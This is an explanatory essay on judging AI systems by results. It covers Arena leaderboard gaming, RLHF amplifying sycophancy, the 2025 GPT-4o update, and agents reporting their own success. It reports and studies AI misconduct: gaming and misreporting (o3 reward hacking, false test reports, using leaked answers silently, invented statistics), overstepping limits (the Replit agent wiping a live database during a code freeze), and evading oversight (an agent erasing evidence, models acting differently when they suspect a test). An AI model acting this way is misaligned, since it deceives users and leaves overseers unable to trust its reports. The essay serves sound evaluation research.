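In July 2026 Arena began checking directly whether answers were true. For a random sample of battles, software splits each answer into factual claims, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. An answer that makes no checkable claims can tie with a truthful one and beat a false one.

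Arena checked more than two million claims this way. It found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave more weight to factuality. Claude models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

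In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about an even chance of including at least one false claim. Voters who don't look anything up will miss many of these errors.

Factuality is also an incomplete measure. An answer that consists of one true but useless sentence gets a perfect score, and the AI agents that check the claims can be wrong. Arena therefore combines factuality with users' votes, giving factuality a default weight of 25%. Users have to switch on this combined ranking, and at launch the leaderboard showed the ranking based on votes by default.

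### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version of the model quickly took second place on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

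LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

Meta's announcement, which Willison also reproduces, partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score to "an experimental chat version". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the site's rules didn't forbid customised versions. Still, a developer who saw Maverick in second place and downloaded it got a different model from the one that had earned the rank. The voters had accurately reported which answers they preferred, but their votes were evidence about a model the developer couldn't get.

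### Publishing the best of many scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. They examined data on two million battles and 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site, then published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

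A company that secretly submits several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can raise its rank even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose one company submits a single model and another submits ten copies of an equally good model. Each of the 11 entries has the same chance of coming top by luck. Ten of them belong to the second company, so its best score will beat the first company's score ten times out of 11.

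The advantage depends on the number of votes. After about 1,000 votes, the chance error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of ten identical copies is rated about 17 points too high on average. That amounts to only 2.4 extra votes in a hundred, but it can move a model up several places where the leading models are close together.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from the site than others. Whenever a model takes part in a battle, its developer can learn what people ask and which answers they prefer. By their estimate, Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. As many as 34% of a day's battles included a model from Google or OpenAI, ten times the highest share for the non-profit Allen AI.

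The researchers trained a model with and without Arena data to measure how much the data helped. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with none. This suggests that companies can use the data to train models for the questions users ask on the site and the answers they prefer.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few battles.

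### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of the paper. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions at once, which suggests the policy had not been clear about this.

The main dispute was about how much a company gains from private testing. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena is probably right about the gain from chance error alone. The calculation used for the ten copies gives about 14 points under Arena's conditions, and ten identical versions could gain 100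 points by chance only if each received about 30 votes.

The 100 points are possible if the versions really differ. Arena argued that in this case the site is helping companies find their best model, as a good benchmark should. That is a fair defence if "best" means most useful, but the Llama 4 episode shows that voters can also favour the model with the longest and most cheerful answers. As Arena said, fresh votes gradually remove a lead that came from luck, but one that came from style remains because new voters like the style too.

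Some other disagreements were partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of "open" models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only downloadable weights (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain from training on Arena data might differ with human voters.

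Arena has since changed several of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" since September 2025 until enough people have voted on the released version. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes the score down.

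Singh and colleagues' most important recommendations were that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Companies can still test several versions in private, and Arena sends the results only to them.

### The ranking in late 2026

The default text ranking used style control by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have, given the uncertainty in the scores. It also discards votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns and from conversations where the user asked a model to identify itself.

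Since May 2026, the ranking has included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It corrects for both biases the same way it corrects for style.

People with a particular task can consult more specialised rankings. In November 2025 Arena introduced an Expert board, which uses only the 5.5% of questions that are most specific and need the most reasoning. It also introduced boards for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law. Other researchers have built separate sites. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses and give reasons for their votes. The paper also describes a similar site that programmers use inside their code editors.

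These boards use more relevant questions, but their voters aren't necessarily more expert. Arena picks questions for the Expert board by how they are written, and a difficult question about drug interactions might come from a pharmacist who can spot a wrong answer or from a patient who can't. In Arena's own fact checks, answers about law and government were the least accurate, and many people ask about these subjects because they don't know the answer.

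*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that votes by non-specialists fail on questions like these. It suggests that a novice might judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it got the urgency right. The argument is plausible and fits what Shekar and colleagues found about medical answers. However, the lead researchers work for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement, and their experiments compare experts with AI judges, not with lay voters.

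Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of Arena's votes with specialists' grades on hard questions for current models. Researchers could fairly easily have doctors grade the answers from a few hundred medical battles between closely ranked models, hiding the models' names and the votes, and check whether the doctors' grades put the models in the same order as the votes.

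## Training AI on users' approval

Arena's votes help people choose between chatbots. Developers also use people's judgements to change how a chatbot answers, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Users who then judge the chatbot by whether its answers seem good apply much the same standard that its developer trained it to meet.

### How ratings become training

The developer has the chatbot write several answers to each of many questions, and people compare or rate them. People can't rate every answer the chatbot will give, so the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings by giving each answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B, usually through Arena's formula with e^(score of B − score of A) replacing the power of 10.

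The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

The reward model's score is a proxy for the raters' approval, which is a proxy for the quality of the answer. If raters consistently make a mistake, the reward model learns to predict it, and training steers the chatbot towards answers that exploit it.

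Suppose that on a hard task 10% of a chatbot's answers are right, 20% are wrong but convincing, and 70% are plainly wrong. If raters reject only the plainly wrong answers, they approve 30% of the total. If training then removes the plainly wrong answers and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, the chatbot improves from being right 10% of the time to about 33%, and raters approve everything it writes. Users who judge as the raters do will think its failure rate has fallen from 70% to zero, although two thirds of its answers are still wrong.

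These raters like right answers and convincing wrong ones equally. If they slightly prefer the wrong ones, perhaps because those sound more confident, training can do more harm than good. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*β* × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The number *β* measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

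If plainly wrong answers score 0, right answers score 4 and convincing wrong answers score 4.2, then by the formula for preferences, raters choose a right answer over a plainly wrong one 98% of the time. But they choose a convincing wrong answer over a right one 55% of the time.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Right | Wrong but convincing | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 20% | 70% |
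| 1 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

Light training nearly triples the chatbot's share of right answers, but heavy training lowers it to below where it started, even though raters reject almost nothing. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see no reason to stop training.

Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To find out how often reward models give sycophantic replies higher scores, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the sycophantic replies had the higher average score.

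They then had a reward model pick the best of several replies from an ordinary chatbot. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. Approval therefore pushed the chatbot towards the truth on most questions but away from it on a large minority.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

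OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the new signal.

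Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' vague unease and released the update.

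The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The users in the trial had favoured the faulty version. A reply that takes your side is pleasant to read, and someone who sees a few has little reason to suspect that the model would have sided with anyone. Still, by OpenAI's account, people discovered the fault by observing the model's behaviour, not by examining its mechanism. Judging by results worked, but only after the update had reached the public and enough people had seen enough replies.

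OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.

### An early experiment on wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone points it out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. They used tasks with known answers so they could count how often people approved wrong answers.

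In the reading task, a small language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two ways, with a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments and with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, they rewarded a different model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

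People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
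|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models' accuracy hardly ever improved. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test or reward signal without doing the task it was meant to measure.

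The reading model got better at inventing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its layout made the fault easy to find.

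### What happened with a newer model

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it drastically shortened the passages during training. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and unsurprisingly learned to be persuasive instead.

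Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose, so the choice of model or the way they prompted it must have mattered too.

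*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check each answer against a long article. The critics' argument is stronger for professional training, where a developer would normally make sure that the reward model could see the evidence. But the team's argument does apply to a user who gives a thumbs-up to the summary of a contract she hasn't read.

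The new experiment also has gaps. It covered only one of the three training set-ups and involved no human judges, so it can't show whether the newer model's remaining mistakes had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can favour misleading answers, and say that user feedback has already had this effect in released products. Together, the two studies suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether whoever gives the reward can see what makes an answer right.

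### Users prefer flattering advice

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel often has no passage to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots answer such questions and how the answers affect people.

They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate collection of harmful or dishonest behaviour, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

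The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to endorse or criticise their actions.

| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Participants' own conflicts |
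|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

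Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so a person who became surer of being right may have been right. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where a crowd had already judged the participant to be in the wrong. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologised.

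The study didn't train any chatbot on these ratings. But a reward model built from them would learn to score replies higher when they endorse the user, which is enough for training to produce more endorsement. Each participant read only one kind of reply, so they couldn't tell that the chatbot would have endorsed almost anyone.

### Failures that users do not report

Ratings also miss any failure that users don't react to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how common such failures are. They used 100,000 English conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

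Three AI models tagged events in each conversation, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, for example by complaining or correcting the chatbot, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others. The silent failures included confident wrong answers and plausible replies to a question the user hadn't asked.

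The share of failures that drew no reaction, four in five, overstates how many users overlook. About 63% of the conversations consisted of one question and one reply, so the user wrote nothing after the reply that could have contained a complaint. Some of these people surely saw that the answer was useless and left. In longer conversations, users did not react to 50% of failures. That figure is a better guide to what users miss, though a person can notice a fault in a long conversation and not bother to mention it.

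The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus 94% of the time when both labelled from the same summaries, but 86% of the time when both read the conversations directly. Cohen's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Even when the two models agree, both can be wrong.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers.

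A developer who trains an AI on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be sure what a user's silence means. The user may have received a good answer, believed a bad one, or given up on the answer. Users' reactions are most informative when users can test the answer. Visible failures were especially common in conversations about software, where people can run the code and see it crash.

### Expert raters

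Developers can reduce these problems by choosing raters who make fewer mistakes. If experts rejected three quarters of the convincing wrong answers in the hard-task example, they would approve 15 answers in every hundred, and ten of those would be right. The share of approved answers that are right would rise from one third to two thirds.

But expertise doesn't help much without time. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were experienced, yet they accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers even before training made those answers more convincing. Experts also cost more than users, who rate answers for free, and on the hardest tasks even experts may not be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

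It may also help to have different people ask the questions and rate the answers. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that a chatbot will become more sycophantic if the people who write the questions also rate the answers, as ChatGPT's users do.

### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can help a rater find faults. It might point to the sentence in a passage that contradicts an answer, write harder tests for a program, or argue for the opposite conclusion. This could help a great deal when the rater can recognise a fault but has no time to look for one.

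Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant can also do harm. Irons and colleagues found that AI explanations made people less likely to notice errors in extracted data.

Some developers replace human raters with AI models that follow written rules. Shapira and colleagues consider this promising because such a model does not have to copy human raters' preference for agreement. But an AI rater given only the information a user has can make the same mistakes as the user.

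### Rewards from checkable outcomes

For some tasks, a developer can reward success directly instead of approval, for example when a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

But the check has to cover what matters. The unreadable programs came from rewarding a checkable outcome, passing two simple tests. An AI agent may also be able to tamper with the check or falsely report that it passed. No test can settle some questions, such as whether someone should apologise to her sister.

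When a developer knows that a user's belief is false, it can subtract points from answers that endorse that belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires software that can recognise agreement even when the chatbot only implies it, and the chatbot may learn to agree in ways that the software misses. The researchers have proved that the penalty works in their mathematical model but have not yet trained a chatbot with it.

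### Delayed feedback

A developer can also wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met their needs. Another AI model played the customers, gave the ratings and simulated what happened after each purchase.

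The version trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims. In one case it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models available had 8K resolution, when none did. Its ratings came from an AI, so replacing human raters had not prevented the problem.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two versions.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
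|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, the shoppers were almost equally satisfied with the two versions, but a few facts about the product were enough to tell the versions apart.

Waiting to collect ratings until users have seen the results suits shopping, because a buyer soon learns whether a television has the right resolution. It is much less useful for advice about a will, where the outcome may be decades away. Simulating the outcome doesn't solve this, since the simulation can include only the consequences that the model running it can predict. Even after a delay, users don't know what would have happened without the advice, so they may give high ratings to advice that made no difference.

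After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help where people eventually discover that the advice was bad. But in Cheng's study, participants were more willing to return to the chatbot if it had flattered them. Someone who takes its advice not to apologise to a friend may lose the friend, blame the friend, and remain a satisfied user for years.

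## AI agents that report on their own success

People who rate a chatbot's answer have at least read it. An AI agent may work for hours, edit hundreds of files and run thousands of commands, then give the user a one-page summary, a list of passed tests and a short demonstration. Few users look at anything else. The agent wrote the summary, often wrote the tests and chose what to demonstrate, so the user is judging the agent by evidence it produced.

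Much of the evidence agents give of their own success is good. A plumber also reports on his own work, and his customers reasonably believe him once they can feel that the radiators are warm. But an agent can write "all tests passed" whether or not it ran any tests, and the user can't tell which happened from that sentence alone.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service creates software from written descriptions. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, recounted the project day by day on X. The app had a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. On about the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the database, even though Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, which barred it from changing anything without his permission.

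Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's replies when he questioned it. The agent wrote that it had deleted the data without permission because it "panicked" when it saw an empty database. It also wrote that Replit's rollback feature could not undo the deletion, but Lemkin tried it and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier hidden bugs with invented data and false test reports, and had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

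Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and called this "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating live databases from development databases. Masad also promised a refund for Lemkin, an investigation, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

The deletion and the false statement about recovery are well documented, but the agent's motives are not. The word "panicked" comes from the agent's own explanation, and Chater and Myers warn against relying on such explanations. Lemkin thought the agent had lied to him, but it may have been guessing about recovery, since Masad said it had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Either way, Lemkin would have given up on his data if he had believed the agent. He found out it was wrong by pressing the button himself.

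### How often agents cheat

In June 2025, METR published an early measurement of how often AI models cheat on tasks, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It tested OpenAI's o3 and other models on two collections of tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on HCAST, a much larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because o3 could read the scoring code in RE-Bench but not in HCAST.

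In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a program that trains a neural network, and the finished network must stay almost identical to the one the original program produces. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the obvious shortcut of copying the network the original program produced and skipping the training. METR reported that o3 cheated in nearly every attempt at this task. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was very good at speeding up programs.

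After o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. It could evidently tell that it was cheating, at least when asked, but telling it not to cheat did not reliably stop it. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, o3 cheated the most of five models, often despite such instructions.

Newer models are better at following instructions not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that could not be solved honestly. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the instructions discouraged it. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, where most tasks are possible.

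In September 2026 Anthropic published rates for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. The first three rows below come from training, where AI classifiers searched the records of the model's attempts at tasks. The last row comes from a separate test in which the solution to a coding task was already in the project's files.

| Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|
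| Final report clearly contradicts what the model did | 0.18% |
| Cheating that earned a reward | 0.06% |
| Attempts to get answers from outside the task's own materials | About 20% |
| Using a leaked answer without telling the user | 70.1% |

The first two rates have fallen a good deal. Opus 4.6 gave a clearly false report in 0.59% of attempts at the same tasks, and every earlier model Anthropic tested had at least twice the rate of rewarded cheating. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a larger improvement on another Anthropic test, which measures how often a model summarises its coding work dishonestly. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

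If the 0.18% applied to ordinary work, someone who gave an agent 1,000 tasks a year would receive about two clearly false reports. The true number could be higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and training tasks may not resemble the user's.

Omissions seem to be much more common than false statements. An agent that copies a leaked answer can truthfully report that it fixed the bug and that the tests pass, without mentioning the copying. This may not matter to a user who only wanted the bug fixed. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the report that the agent can fix the next bug, when there is no leaked answer to copy.

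Training can also accidentally teach agents to cheat. Anthropic found that some of its training environments for computer use showed the model a login screen without supplying a password, so the model earned rewards by guessing one. About half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic had checked them beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts. It has removed the affected environments from future training until it can improve them.

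### Comparing the report with the log

The most direct way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the log, which records the agent's instructions, its steps and their results. In one conversation that Anthropic examined, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that conversation. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, and the tool's output described the results as invented. This is useful confirmation, but the log alone is enough to show that there were no runs.

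Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026) that nobody should rely on an agent's test scores without examining its logs. They collected examples of misleading scores from published research and from hundreds of logs they read themselves, and sorted the examples by the wrong conclusion each score would have supported.

| Conclusion drawn from the score | How it can be wrong | Example found in logs |
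|---|---|---|
| The agent has, or lacks, the ability | Cheating raises the score, or a faulty test lowers it | Agents found the answers to a test online; strict marking understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% |
| The agent will be useful in real work | The test leaves out something that matters in practice | The people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a coding test |
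| The agent is safe to use | A good average score hides harmful actions | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

One case study is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy. A strict scoring method counts only the tasks that an agent would complete in five out of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score about 33%, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

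Kirgis and colleagues had two AI models read the logs of failed attempts and then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In several, the answer key required the agent to cancel a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly refused failed the task, and only someone who read the conversation alongside the policy could see that it had done the right thing.

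Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the original 50 raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent could reliably complete 10.4 tasks before the removal and 10 after, so it had almost never been able to pass the faulty ones. The researchers looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises a score whether or not they are faulty. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of those were also on the researchers' list.

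In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on these tasks, even though the two models had similar overall scores. An airline choosing between them would want to know this.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. They are answering the objection that "a win is a win", even by an unexpected route, which is close to the argument for judging AI by its results. The objection therefore holds when the user needs only the result in front of her and can see that it is right, but not when she uses that result to decide what to trust the agent with next.

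Better tests would help, but a test that seems sound can fail when a more capable model takes it, as Anthropic found with the login screens.

People can't read millions of words of logs, and the AI models they use instead make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. But when people checked the tasks that GPT-5 had flagged as faulty in the airline test, a third were sound. AI models are useful for finding suspicious cases, but someone has to check what they find.

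Logs are also useful only if they are protected from tampering and searched well. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR report on an internal OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its result. Logs should therefore be stored where the agent can't change them. A search can still miss incidents when the logs are intact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 logs for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The search found three incidents but left out a set of logs that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs and found no others as serious.

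### The guarded diamond

All these checks depend on evidence the agent can't control. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined a case in which nobody has such evidence.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It operates the doors, locks and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so he judges it by whether a camera still shows the diamond at the end of the day. But the picture would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. If the developer trains the system by rewarding it whenever the camera shows a diamond, a plan that protects the diamond and a plan that tampers with the camera to show one earn the same reward.

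The owner could ask the system whether the diamond is really there. It may well have the information, because it had to predict the effects of its own actions. The hard part is training it to answer honestly. If the developer trains it on thousands of questions to which people know the answers, it could learn to report either what is true or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the camera is accurate, so both do perfectly in training. They differ only when something has tampered with the camera, and in those cases the people marking the answers would mark them wrongly. Mahran derives the same limit for an evaluator who can't perceive a difference.

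The thought experiment challenges the second premise of the argument from results, that users can observe whether they got the result. The owner wants a diamond but sees a picture of one. Similarly, an agent's user wants working software but sees a summary and a row of green ticks.

In practice, people can usually get other evidence. The owner can walk into the vault or take the diamond to a jeweller, just as Lemkin tried the rollback instead of taking the agent's word. Several independent checks are much harder to defeat than one. If tampering has a 50% chance of getting past each of four independent checks, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting past all of them. But four cameras on a network the system controls may be no better than one.

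Later consequences also expose many false pictures, as when the owner of a missing diamond tries to sell it. Discovering the loss late may be soon enough for a deleted database with a backup, but not for a stolen diamond. Bajaj examined 36 publicly documented failures of computer systems and classified 53% as silent, meaning that they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample can't include failures that nobody discovered.

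One of Bajaj's examples is Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999. It reported shortfalls in branch accounts that didn't exist, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. Horizon was ordinary software with no goal of misleading anyone. Many of the accused insisted that the figures were wrong, so independent evidence was available from the start. The Post Office trusted the system's records instead, and the courts didn't begin overturning the convictions until many years later.

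### Agents that suspect a test

Formal tests can provide independent evidence, but a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

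A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does by using AI to examine models' internal activity during safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the test records for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

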